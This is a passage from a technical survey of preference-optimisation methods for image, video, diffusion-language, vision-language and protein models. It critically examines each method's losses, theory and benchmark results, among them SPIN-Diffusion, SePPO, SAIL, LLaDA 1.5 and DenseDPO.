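Qwen-Image is a flow-matching model, so its network predicts the direction from the clean image to the noise instead of the noise. The loss is otherwise the same. Most of the compute goes to generating images, because sixteen images at 35 steps take 560 passes through the network for each prompt, while the loss needs only four predictions. The example still fits on four GPUs because it trains only a small set of added weights for 300 updates.

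### Nash and negative preference optimisation

*Towards General Preference Alignment* builds on online training with Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent circular preferences, so the paper replaces the reward with the probability that one image is preferred to another. This defines a game between two policies, each optimised to produce the preferred image while staying near the reference model. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing alone. The method approaches this equilibrium by repeatedly training the current policy on pairs generated by its previous version.

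In practice, the change from online Diffusion-DPO is small. The single reference model gives way to a mixture of the original model, with weight γ, and the previous policy, with weight 1 − γ. At γ = 1 the method is online Diffusion-DPO. An even mixture worked best, as these scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts show:

| γ | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (online Diffusion-DPO) | 21.26 | 0.69 |
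| 8/9 | 21.40 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 21.48 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 0.78 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 0.81 |

On SDXL, images from the Nash method beat the original model's in 77% to 78% of comparisons, against 72% to 75% for online Diffusion-DPO.

The gain may have a simpler explanation than game theory. If the reward were fixed and each round solved exactly, repeated training with γ = 1/2 would converge to the policy that ordinary DPO gives with half the β. In the earlier two-response example, the probability of the better response would end at 88% instead of 73%. Online Diffusion-DPO with a smaller β is therefore the natural control.

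The experiments don't test circular preferences either. For each prompt, *Towards General Preference Alignment* ranks eight images with five scoring models and pairs the image with the best average rank with the one with the worst. Each image's average rank is a single number, so the resulting preferences among the eight images can't be circular. The same five models also grade the results, which favours any method that optimises hard for them.

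Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization (Diff-NPO) is different from the Nash method, despite the similar abbreviation (Diff.-NPO). It modifies classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler amplifies the difference. According to *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* (Tee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), ordinary preference training improves both predictions in the same way, so it does little to increase the difference between them. Negative preference optimisation trains a second model on the same pairs with winner and loser swapped. During generation, this model's prediction replaces the one made without the prompt, which steers the image away from what people dislike.

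Two separately trained models tend to work badly together, so the original method blends their weights, which dilutes what the negative model has learned. Training two models also doubles the compute. Tee and colleagues instead train one network, with normal labels when it receives the prompt and swapped labels when it doesn't. Their first attempt produced increasingly blurred images as the winners became less likely. To stop this, they replaced the policy's probability of the loser with a blend of the policy's and the reference model's. This caps the loser's contribution to the margin, so beyond a certain point the loss can fall only if the model gets better at the winner.

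### Reinforcement learning with the scores themselves

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own images, but it uses the scores directly. DDPO (2023) treats each denoising step as a decision, scores the finished image, and makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Some of its rewards are simple and hand-written, such as how well an image compresses. DPOK (2023) adds a KL penalty.

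Flow-GRPO (2025) applied the group-based method GRPO to flow-matching models. These models normally generate images deterministically, so their steps have no useful probabilities, and Flow-GRPO adds randomness to the sampling to provide them. It also showed that training can use far fewer denoising steps than final generation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* relies on this result when it generates its training images in 10 steps. Work on policy optimisation for diffusion models has continued in 2026 with methods such as AEGPO, which uses entropy to guide training.

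As with language models, GRPO learns from the whole group of outputs, while the online DPO recipe keeps only one winner and one loser. For images, reinforcement learning also needs the probabilities of the steps the model took, whereas the DPO recipe needs no record of sampling, works with any sampler and can learn from human choices that have no scores. VeRL-Omni uses Flow-GRPO's text-rendering prompts for its DPO example, so the two methods would be easy to compare directly on the same task. The papers on preference losses above mostly compare their methods with one another and with fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether any of them beats reinforcement learning when a good reward is available.

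## Training on preferred images alone with rivals from earlier checkpoints

Diffusion-DPO needs a losing image for every winning one, but many collections, such as an illustrator's portfolio or a catalogue of product photographs, contain only finished images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning can use this data, but it only trains the model to imitate the images. Another option is to keep the DPO loss and have the model generate a rival for each image. SPIN-Diffusion always treats this rival as the loser, while SePPO sometimes treats it as a second winner.

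### SPIN-Diffusion: the model's own image always loses

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a language-model method, to diffusion models. For each captioned image, the model from the previous round generates another image from the same caption. In the loss, the dataset's image is the winner, the generated image is the loser, and the previous round's model is the reference. The newly trained model then becomes the generator and reference for the next round.

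Yuan and colleagues make this loss practical with the same two approximations as Diffusion-DPO. One part of the loss's gradient lowers the error on the dataset's image, as fine-tuning does, and another raises the error on the generated image.

Two theorems describe where this process can stop. Another round with a suitable scale factor will still change the model if it hasn't reached the lowest possible denoising error on the dataset. Once the model reproduces the dataset's distribution exactly, another round has nothing to correct, because the two kinds of image are indistinguishable and the two parts of the gradient cancel on average. Neither theorem guarantees that repeated rounds will reach that point.

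Yuan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic for three rounds of 50, 500 and 200 updates. The table gives average scores on 500 test prompts. The aesthetic score measures an image's visual appeal, regardless of the prompt. HPS values are multiplied by 100.

| Training | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 26.99 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
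| Fine-tuning on winners | 21.45 | 27.49 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 21.59 | 27.24 | 0.96 | 5.86 |
| Diffusion-DPO, their own run | 21.89 | 27.53 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 27.28 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 27.51 | 1.11 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 27.59 | 1.12 | 6.25 |

This is a good result for a method that doesn't train on the dataset's losing images. But the abstract's claim that SPIN-Diffusion beats the alternatives on every metric by the second round holds only against the released Diffusion-DPO model. The paper's own Diffusion-DPO run still had a slightly higher HPS score in that round. On a larger set of 3,200 prompts, the third-round model's PickScore was only 0.04 above the released model's, and its ImageReward was slightly lower.

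The third-round model's clearest gain is in the aesthetic score, which is also the least informative of the four. In direct comparisons with Yuan and colleagues' own Diffusion-DPO run, the model won 87% of the time on aesthetics but 56% to 62% on the other three scores. When they tested the scores on image pairs for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, the aesthetic score agreed with the human choice 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 74% for PickScore.

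Refreshing the rivals seems essential. When Yuan and colleagues extended the first round, with rivals still drawn from the original model, PickScore and HPS fell. Starting a second round from the same checkpoint, with new rivals and a new reference, raised both scores. The third round added little, but its learning rate was 400 times lower than before, so it couldn't have changed the model much.

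### When the model's own image is better

SPIN-Diffusion assumes that the dataset's image is better than the generated image for the same prompt. This assumption can be wrong, and is wrong more often as the model improves.

SPIN-Diffusion draws its losers from the reference model. In the formula given earlier for DPO's ideal policy with independently drawn winners and losers, the loser distribution and the reference model therefore cancel at β = 1, and the ideal policy is the dataset's distribution. Suppose 60% of the dataset's images for a prompt are good. A model that produces good images 30% of the time should rise to 60%, but one that already does so 80% of the time should fall to 60%, because its good images are among the losers.

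A smaller β makes both changes larger. At β = 0.5, the model at 80% would fall to 36%. The model at 30% would rise to 84%, above the dataset's level, and the next round would return it to 30%. Real training takes limited steps, so it wouldn't change the models this much, but the example shows that repeated self-play can overshoot and that it doesn't detect when a model has surpassed its data.

This matters for stronger generators such as SDXL, which got slightly worse when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned it on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images. Yuan and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the preferred images are clearly better than what that model generates.

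### DITTO: a handful of demonstrations

The assumption is safer when the goal is to imitate one person. If a user wants emails in their own style, the emails they wrote are almost by definition better than the model's attempts. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which adapts a language model to a user's writing from fewer than ten examples.

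DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations. It then repeatedly samples responses from the current model and trains with the DPO loss on batches made up of:

- 70% pairs in which a demonstration beats a response from the current model
- 20% "replay" pairs in which a demonstration beats a response from an earlier version
- 10% pairs in which a later version's response beats an earlier version's

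A few demonstrations can supply many comparisons. Generating ten responses per demonstration in each of four rounds turns seven demonstrations into 280 pairs, each with a demonstration and a generated response.

The last kind of pair relies on the model improving every round. Shaikh and colleagues admit that this isn't guaranteed, and in their tests performance dipped in the second round and got worse after more than six rounds. Their theory defines the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, which makes the labels right on average, but it also gives a condition under which the trained model outperforms the demonstrations. Both can be true only if the few demonstrations are worse than what the demonstrator usually writes.

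Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to imitate 20 authors, using seven texts from each, and asked GPT-4 which of two outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO won 72% of its comparisons with rival methods on emails and blog posts and 83% on news articles, while fine-tuning alone won 57% and 74%. When 16 people supplied their own emails and judged the results blind, DITTO won 69% and fine-tuning 56%.

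The ablations, on the emails and blog posts, are more relevant to images:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| Without pairs between model versions | 68.1% |
| Without replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All responses sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

Fresh rivals help here too, as do rivals from older versions. But updating the reference, which SPIN-Diffusion does every round, was the most damaging change. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since each update lets the model move further towards the same seven texts. SPIN-Diffusion used hundreds of thousands of images and only three rounds, so its risk of overfitting may be much lower.

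### SePPO: a rival that can change sides

Zhang and colleagues developed SePPO for images, also without a reward model or human-labelled losers. It differs from SPIN-Diffusion in choosing the earlier model at random and in deciding for each pair whether the rival should count against the dataset's image. One update works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and its winning image from the dataset.
2. Draw one of the model's saved checkpoints at random. It serves as both generator and reference.
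3. Generate a rival image for the prompt with this checkpoint.
4. Add noise to both images, and have the current model and the checkpoint predict it.
5. Compare the two models' denoising errors on the winning image. If the current model's error is lower, treat the rival as a loser. If the checkpoint's error is lower, treat the rival as a winner.
6. Compute the loss and update the current model.

In the notation used for Diffusion-DPO, the loss is

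L_SePPO = −log σ( s · [a · (e_r − e_r,old) − (e_w − e_w,old)] )

Here e_w and e_r are the current model's errors on the winner and the rival, "old" marks the checkpoint's errors, and s is the scale factor. The sign a is +1 when the current model fits the winner better and −1 when the checkpoint does. If a is always +1, this is the Diffusion-DPO loss with a generated loser.

Two cases with s = 10 show the effect of the sign. The errors on the rival are the same in both.

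| | Current model fits the winner better | Checkpoint fits the winner better |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's error: current, checkpoint | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.20 |
| Rival's error: current, checkpoint | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.15 |
| Sign a | +1 | −1 |
| Argument of the sigmoid | 10 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.4 | 10 × (−0.02 − 0.02) = −0.4 |
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.913 |
| Loss without the flip | 0.513 | 0.693 |
| Next update | Lowers the winner's error, raises the rival's | Lowers both errors |

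In the second case, the higher error on the rival would lower the unflipped loss, exactly offsetting the effect of the worse fit to the winner. Both changes raise the flipped loss, and the weight on the pair rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a checkpoint that fits the winner better is probably the better model, so the current model can learn from the checkpoint's image. But the rule does not depend on the quality of that rival image. The rival has the same errors in both columns, yet it counts as a loser in one and a winner in the other. A rival with a badly drawn hand would count as a winner whenever the checkpoint fit the dataset's image better.

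The flip can also be seen as a way to pull the current model back towards the checkpoint when its fit to the winner has worsened. A checkpoint tends to have low errors on images it generated itself, so training the current model to fit those images moves it towards the checkpoint. This could be useful even if the rival is a poor image.

The rule also makes the loss jump when the two models' errors on the winner are almost equal. With the rival's errors as above, a tiny change in the error on the winner switches the loss between 0.60 and 0.80 and reverses the direction of the update on the rival. Denoising errors vary with the random step and noise, so chance will often decide close cases.

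### What the flip contributes

The table gives PickScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

| Training | PickScore |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | 21.32 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 21.55 |
| SePPO without the flip (rival always loses) | 20.88 |
| SePPO with the rival's term dropped instead of flipped | 21.56 |
| SePPO with fixed rules for choosing the checkpoint | 21.41 and 21.34 |
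| SePPO | 21.57 |

The SPIN-Diffusion score here is lower than the 22.00 that Yuan and colleagues report because they generated five images for each prompt and kept the best. Only scores from the same table are comparable.

SePPO leads SPIN-Diffusion by only 0.02 on PickScore, and its aesthetic score is lower. The aesthetic score is a weak guide to human choices, so the lower value is little evidence against SePPO. But the PickScore lead is also little evidence for it, because two models trained with Diffusion-DPO in Yuan and colleagues' table differ by 0.30, 15 times as much. The abstract says that SePPO surpasses all previous approaches on the image benchmarks, but on this evidence SePPO and SPIN-Diffusion are about equal on PickScore.

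Without the flip, SePPO scores 0.69 lower and ends up well below plain fine-tuning. Dropping the rival's term recovers all but 0.01 of that difference. The flip's benefit therefore comes from removing a harmful push against the rival, and there is almost no sign that the model learns anything useful by treating the rival as a winner. A simpler method that drops the term and never flips its sign would do just as well on this score.

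The ablation also doesn't show that generated rivals work poorly as losers in general. SPIN-Diffusion always treats them as losers and still reached 21.55. SePPO without the flip uses almost the same method, apart from the random checkpoints, and scored 0.67 lower. Such a large difference suggests that the training settings matter a lot, and that settings chosen for the full method may not suit the version without the flip.

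Choosing the checkpoint at random has better support. It beat the fixed rules by 0.16 and 0.23, and DITTO's replay pairs, which serve a similar purpose, also helped. Mixing old and new checkpoints gives more varied rivals and keeps some older references in use. Nobody has tested whether random older checkpoints would also remove the need for Kang and colleagues' drift limit on reference updates.

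For someone with a collection of good images, the most important comparison is with plain fine-tuning on the same preferred images. SePPO has a more substantial advantage there, at 0.25, but it requires generating a rival for each training image, while fine-tuning requires no generation.

Each image in Pick-a-Pic's winning set is there because a person preferred it to another image. SePPO doesn't see the rejected image, but it benefits from the choice, so "no paired human data" describes the algorithm's input better than how the dataset was made. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on an image drawn at random from each pair, which removes this advantage. That version is a better test of how SePPO would perform on a portfolio or catalogue that nobody has filtered by pairwise comparison.

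### Does a better fit mean a better model?

The theorem behind the flip links a lower denoising error on the winner to a higher probability of generating it. The proof treats Jensen's inequality as an equality, so it compares lower bounds on the log-probabilities as if they were the log-probabilities.

The model with the higher bound can be less likely to produce the image. Suppose the checkpoint's bound for an image is −98 and its true log-probability is −97, while the current model's bound is −100 and its true log-probability is −95. The checkpoint has the higher bound, but the current model is more likely to produce the image. Such reversals may be uncommon, because the two models are closely related and their bounds are probably off by similar amounts, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

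Even if the probabilities were exact, the probability a model assigns to one image would be weak evidence of the quality of its samples. A model could assign a high probability to a particular photograph of a dog because it has nearly memorised it, and still draw other dogs badly. A model that has learned to produce a wider range of good dogs may give that photograph less probability than before. Averaged over many images, the comparison gives some indication of how well each model fits the dataset. It is noisy for a single image, but SePPO uses it there to decide the direction of an update.

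The paper also tracks how often the flip occurs during training, but the rate as defined seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of it. A likely cause is that the code in an appendix uses the opposite sign convention from the main equation. The curve therefore can't show how often the method treated rivals as winners. Anyone implementing SePPO should check the sign against a worked case like the second one above, where the update should lower both errors.

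The later dissertation by Lan, one of SePPO's co-authors, has no chapter on the method and so offers no corrected proof or further experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also applied SePPO to text-to-video generation and report strong results. Video is an attractive use for the method because ranked pairs are hard to collect. However, generating rivals also takes the most compute for video, since the checkpoint has to produce a whole clip for each one. The result shows that the approach can work for another kind of output, but the image ablations remain the main evidence on the flip.

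### SAIL: letting the model rank its own images

A developer who can afford some human comparisons has another option. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, begin with 50,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about 6% of the full set, and use the trained model itself to label more. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate eight images for each new prompt with the current model.
2. Score each image by its implicit reward, computed from the current and original models' denoising errors and averaged over ten random draws of step and noise.
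3. Pair the highest-scoring image with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the original human pairs, and train with Diffusion-DPO.

Unlike SePPO's rule, this score depends on the image being judged. But it only extends what the model learned from the first 50,000 pairs, including any mistakes, to new prompts, so it can't add new information about human taste.

The table compares SAIL with Diffusion-DPO trained on the full set, using 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

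| Model and training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untrained | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50,000 pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, after three rounds | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| SDXL, untrained | 22.13 | 0.69 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 22.59 | 0.93 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
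| Diffusion-DPO, 50,000 pairs | 22.40 | 0.87 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| SAIL, after two rounds | 22.51 | 0.98 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

SAIL scores higher than full-data Diffusion-DPO in three of the four columns, but lower on PickScore with both models. This exception is important because PickScore agreed best with human choices in Yuan and colleagues' check. He and colleagues write that SAIL consistently outperforms earlier methods, but it is more defensible to conclude that SAIL comes close to the full-data result with 6% of the labels, which is still impressive.

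Much of the gain comes from the human pairs. On SDXL, the initial training on 50,000 pairs raised PickScore by 0.27, and the two rounds of self-labelling added 0.11. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the corresponding gains were 0.18 and 0.20.

Self-labelling with SAIL also helped a model that had already trained on all the human data, so the method can do more than save on labels. Two rounds with new prompts raised the PickScore of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained with full-data Diffusion-DPO from 21.07 to 21.27, and its ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.43. But this experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the model's rankings from that of extra training on new prompts. Repeating it with randomly assigned winners would help to separate them.

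He and colleagues also tested pairing two images at random and letting the model choose the winner. After one round, this gave an ImageReward of 0.106, compared with 0.114 for pairing the best image with the worst. Replacing the model's scores with those of an external aesthetic model raised the aesthetic score to 5.53, against 5.46 for SAIL, but HPS fell slightly below its level before the round. The model's own ranking gave more balanced gains because the model had learned from general human preferences and not from a single quality such as visual appeal.

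A model trained on its own rankings can still get worse. Without the human pairs, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 in the second round, while the mixed version rose to 20.95. Images from different random seeds began to look alike, and the model's predicted probability that the chosen winner was better often exceeded 90%. The model became more confident as its rankings became less accurate. Mixing helps because the human pairs keep correcting the model, but self-improvement still has a limit. On the separate PartiPrompts set, PickScore barely changed in the last round, from 21.62 to 21.61, and ImageReward fell from 0.320 to 0.307.

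SAIL replaces human labelling with computation. Three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 use 50,000 prompts in total, with eight images generated for each, or 400,000 images. Each image takes 50 denoising steps, so each prompt takes 400. Scoring the eight images with both models takes another 160 noise predictions per prompt.

### Making a loser by damaging the winner

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid both generating images and guessing which image is better. During training, they make each losing image by transforming a good one, either lowering its visual quality or breaking the match between image and text. To break the match, they can use a random image from the dataset, which is unlikely to fit the prompt.

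Like fine-tuning, the method needs only captioned images. *SUDO* (2025) describes the same approach and reports substantial improvements over fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and better results than DPO with human-labelled pairs.

The labels are much more reliable than SPIN-Diffusion's, because a blurred copy is worse than the original whatever the model's current ability. But the model learns to avoid the defects that the developer chose to add. If it never produces blurred images but often draws hands with six fingers, blurred losers teach it little about drawing hands, while rivals from its own checkpoints would contain the extra fingers. Damaged losers may also be too easy to tell from the winners, and easy losers can contribute to the squeezing effect in language and vision-language models.

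## Preference training for video, text diffusion, vision-language and protein models

Developers have also applied DPO to diffusion language models, protein design models, vision-language models and video generators. Each needs preference pairs and a way to estimate how likely the model is to produce a given output. Estimating that likelihood is the harder part for diffusion language models and protein design models, while the preference pairs are the main difficulty for vision-language and video models.

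### Diffusion language models: a noisy margin

A diffusion language model starts from a response in which every token is masked and fills in the tokens over several steps. LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, works this way. Its exact probability for a response is out of reach, as with images, but a lower bound on the log-probability is easy to estimate:

1. Choose at random how many of the response's L tokens to hide, and call this number l.
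2. Hide l tokens at random.
3. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and multiply by L/l.

Averaging this over many draws gives the bound. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound in place of the log-probability in the DPO loss. Each pair needs four estimates, as in Diffusion-DPO.

The noise in these estimates doesn't average out, because the sigmoid is curved. Suppose the true margin is 2 and the noise adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The pair's weight in the gradient should be 0.12, but the noisy margins of 5 and −1 give weights of 0.01 and 0.73, which average 0.37. Training therefore gives too much weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

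Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise by taking more draws and using a different masking level for each. They also give the policy and the reference model the same masked copies, so that much of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The table shows the effect on the variance of the margin and on three benchmarks.

| Draws per estimate | Variance of margin | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | Arena-Hard |
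|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4, all at one masking level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, at different levels | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8, at different levels (LLaDA 1.5) | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, at different levels, separate copies for the two models | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Going from one draw to eight accounts for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K, but only 0.8 of the 4.3 gained on Arena-Hard. In the last row, separate copies made the margin's variance about a thousand times larger, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was the highest of all. This is likely because the reference model's noise affects the update only through the pair's weight, which is always between 0 and 1. The gradient's variance rose much less, from 2.5 to 10.6.

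Eight draws take about eight times the computation of one, though Zhu and colleagues estimate the total at under 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. The 350,000 pairs came from an internal collection, with some responses replaced by the outputs of more advanced language models, so training was offline and at least partly off-policy. The benchmark gains are relative to LLaDA before training on any of this data, so they combine the effect of the loss with that of the new responses.

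### Learning from single ratings

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, put the same bound into the KTO loss, which needs only responses marked good or bad. Their method is called ELBO-KTO, after the evidence lower bound. KTO also needs a baseline for how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and estimating that drift for a diffusion language model takes too much computation. They replace it with the average over the current batch:

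loss = λ · [1 − σ(β · s · (r − b))]

Here r is the policy's bound minus the reference model's, b is the batch average of r, and s is +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The weight λ can differ between good and bad responses. Adding the baseline raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points in three settings.

The batch average has a drawback that Jindal and colleagues don't discuss. If every response in the batch becomes less likely by the same factor, r and b fall together and the loss stays the same. This version therefore lacks ordinary KTO's protection against good responses becoming less likely.

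With GPT-4o mini as judge, the trained model beat LLaDA in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. Jindal and colleagues say this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It favours their method because they trained on other examples from the two datasets that supplied the test prompts. Both datasets were also made by splitting up the pairs in paired collections. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the main reason to want an unpaired method, would be messier.

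### Proteins: several judges and a higher temperature

Inverse folding is the task of finding an amino acid sequence that will fold into a given three-dimensional protein backbone. ProteinMPNN, a widely used model for this task, fills in the amino acids in random order. The probability it assigns to a sequence depends on the order, and a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^158 possible orders. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* averages the probability over a few random orders and, following Zhu and colleagues, uses the same orders for the policy and the reference model.

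A useful protein must also dissolve, survive heat and so on, and these goals can conflict. Training runs in semi-online rounds:

1. The current model writes eight sequences for each backbone.
2. Separate computer models predict each property, such as solubility, stability under heat, and how closely the folded sequence would match the backbone.
3. For each property, the eight sequences are ranked, and first is paired with fifth, second with sixth, and so on. Pairs with too small a difference in score are dropped.
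4. The model trains on equal numbers of pairs from each property, then begins the next round.

The loss for a pair is −log σ(w · (m − offset)), where m is the DPO margin and w is the property's weight. The offset is a weighted sum of the winner's leads on the other properties. If the more soluble sequence folds less accurately, its lead on folding accuracy is negative, which lowers the offset, so a smaller margin gives the same loss. The offset has the same form as ODPO's, so the normalising constant Z(x) still cancels.

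The model generates its training sequences at a temperature of 1.0 and its final designs at 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power, so an amino acid with a probability of 40% becomes about 18 times as likely as one with 30%. Eight training sequences generated at 0.1 would therefore be nearly identical and yield few usable pairs.

The table gives results for natural protein structures. SolubleMPNN and HyperMPNN are versions of ProteinMPNN that other researchers trained on selected proteins, and MoMPNN is the new model. All scores range from 0 to 1.

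| Model | Match to backbone | Solubility | Heat stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.769 |
| SolubleMPNN | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| MoMPNN, trained for solubility | 0.738 | 0.884 | 0.747 |
| HyperMPNN | 0.706 | 0.719 | 0.929 |
| MoMPNN, trained for heat stability | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.947 |

MoMPNN improves the target property while barely changing the match to the backbone. But the property left out of training gets slightly worse in both versions, and no version in the results was trained for solubility and heat stability together. The same predictors chose the training pairs and produced these scores, and nobody has yet made the proteins in a laboratory, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the predictors' errors.

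### Do off-policy winners stop producing gradients?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes its answer one token at a time, so DPO can use the answer's exact probability. The usual aim is to reduce hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. In many datasets, a person or a stronger model corrects the model's answer, and the corrected text becomes the preferred answer.

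Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that DPO can't learn from such winners because they are off-policy. They reason that as the reference model's probability for the winner approaches zero, the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref) goes to infinity, so the pair's weight, σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), goes to zero and the update vanishes.

This holds the policy's probability fixed while the reference model's shrinks, but the two models are equal when training starts. Their ratio is then 1 however unlikely the winner is, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The implicit reward can become huge only after the policy has made the winner far more likely, which is the aim of training. Unlikely winners even get a larger initial gradient, because the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

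Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, had already made a more careful version of the argument. They say that the weight is 0.5 before the first update and then shrinks before the winner is likely enough for the model to write it. This can happen if, for example, the winner is a corrected answer that starts e^60 times less likely than the loser, the model's own answer, and β = 0.1. Once the winner has become e^30 times more likely, with the loser's probability unchanged, the margin is 3 and the weight is below 0.05, but the winner is still ten trillion times less likely than the loser. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single update could be enough to shrink the weight, which seems unlikely at this β.

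The problem is therefore that learning stalls too early, which calls for a remedy other than excluding preferred answers that the model didn't generate. Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers, then use the result as DPO's starting point and reference. With 4,800 examples, they report a hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark 13.26% lower than that of the previous best method, which used 16,000.

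Zhang, Li and colleagues instead have the reference model write both answers before training. In one kind of pair, the model writes the winning answer when it also sees an enlarged crop of the region it attended to, and the losing answer when that region is partly erased. In the other kind, it writes the losing answer from a noisy image. It writes the winning answer from the clean image, using a decoding method that amplifies the difference between the two.

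The paper calls these pairs on-policy by definition, but the DPO loss scores both answers on the original image or the noisy one. An answer that was likely with the enlarged crop may be unlikely without it. The method also doesn't check that the winner is correct, since it filters pairs only by fluency and the gap between the two log-probabilities.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are still good. "Human corrections" here means ordinary DPO on RLHF-V, a dataset of answers that people corrected.

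| Training | POPE (F1, higher is better) | HallusionBench accuracy | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 48.2% | 36.4% |
| DPO on human corrections | 86.4 | 51.3% | 34.5% |
| P²-DPO | 87.4 | 55.6% | 26.7% |
| P²-DPO without its extra loss | 86.2 | 53.4% | 33.1% |

The extra loss rewards the model for favouring the winning answer more strongly when it sees the crop than when the region is erased. Without this loss, P²-DPO does slightly worse than human corrections on POPE and only a little better on AMBER, so the source of the pairs explains only part of the improvement. The ablation gives the full method an AMBER rate of 29.3% instead of 26.7%, so small differences on that test mean little. The gains were much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where HallusionBench accuracy rose from 58.1% to 58.6%, compared with 59.1% for human corrections.

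### Video: people prefer the clip that barely moves

Video generators are mostly diffusion or flow-matching models, so the denoising error again takes the place of the log-probability. *SePPO* also tests its method on video, but pairs that work well for images cause a new problem for video. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) points out that current models make clean clips when motion is slow and flawed ones when it is fast. When annotators compare two clips made from independent noise, they often choose the one that barely moves. DPO then teaches the model to avoid motion because stillness is a trait the winners happen to share, as in the bullet-point problem.

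They give both clips the same motion. To make each clip, they mix the same real video with a different sample of noise, at 65% to 80%, and have the model remove the noise. The early steps of generation determine the overall motion, and both clips skip most of those steps, so they differ mainly in details such as whether hands are distorted.

Length causes a separate difficulty because one of two five-second clips may be better at the start and the other at the end. A single label preferring the first clip would also train the model to imitate its worse ending. Wu and colleagues therefore have people label each one-second segment, which works because the two clips show the same action at the same moment. The loss compares the clips' denoising errors in each segment, uses the label to set the sign of the difference, and sums the results inside one sigmoid. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won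 at least one segment.

The table gives results on a set of 419 prompts about human action. The motion score measures how much movement the video contains, and a reward model supplies the visual quality score.

| Training | Motion | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 0.112 |
| DPO, clips from independent noise | 72.6 | 0.172 |
| DPO, clips from the same real video | 80.0 | 0.152 |
| DenseDPO (same real video, a label per second) | 84.7 | 0.179 |

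Giving both clips in a pair the same motion recovers most of what DPO lost but lowers visual quality, probably because the clips are so alike. Labelling each second separately makes up for this loss in quality. Wu and colleagues emphasise that DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs instead of 30,000, but they also say the annotation took about as much time, so the method reduces the number of videos needed but not the labour.

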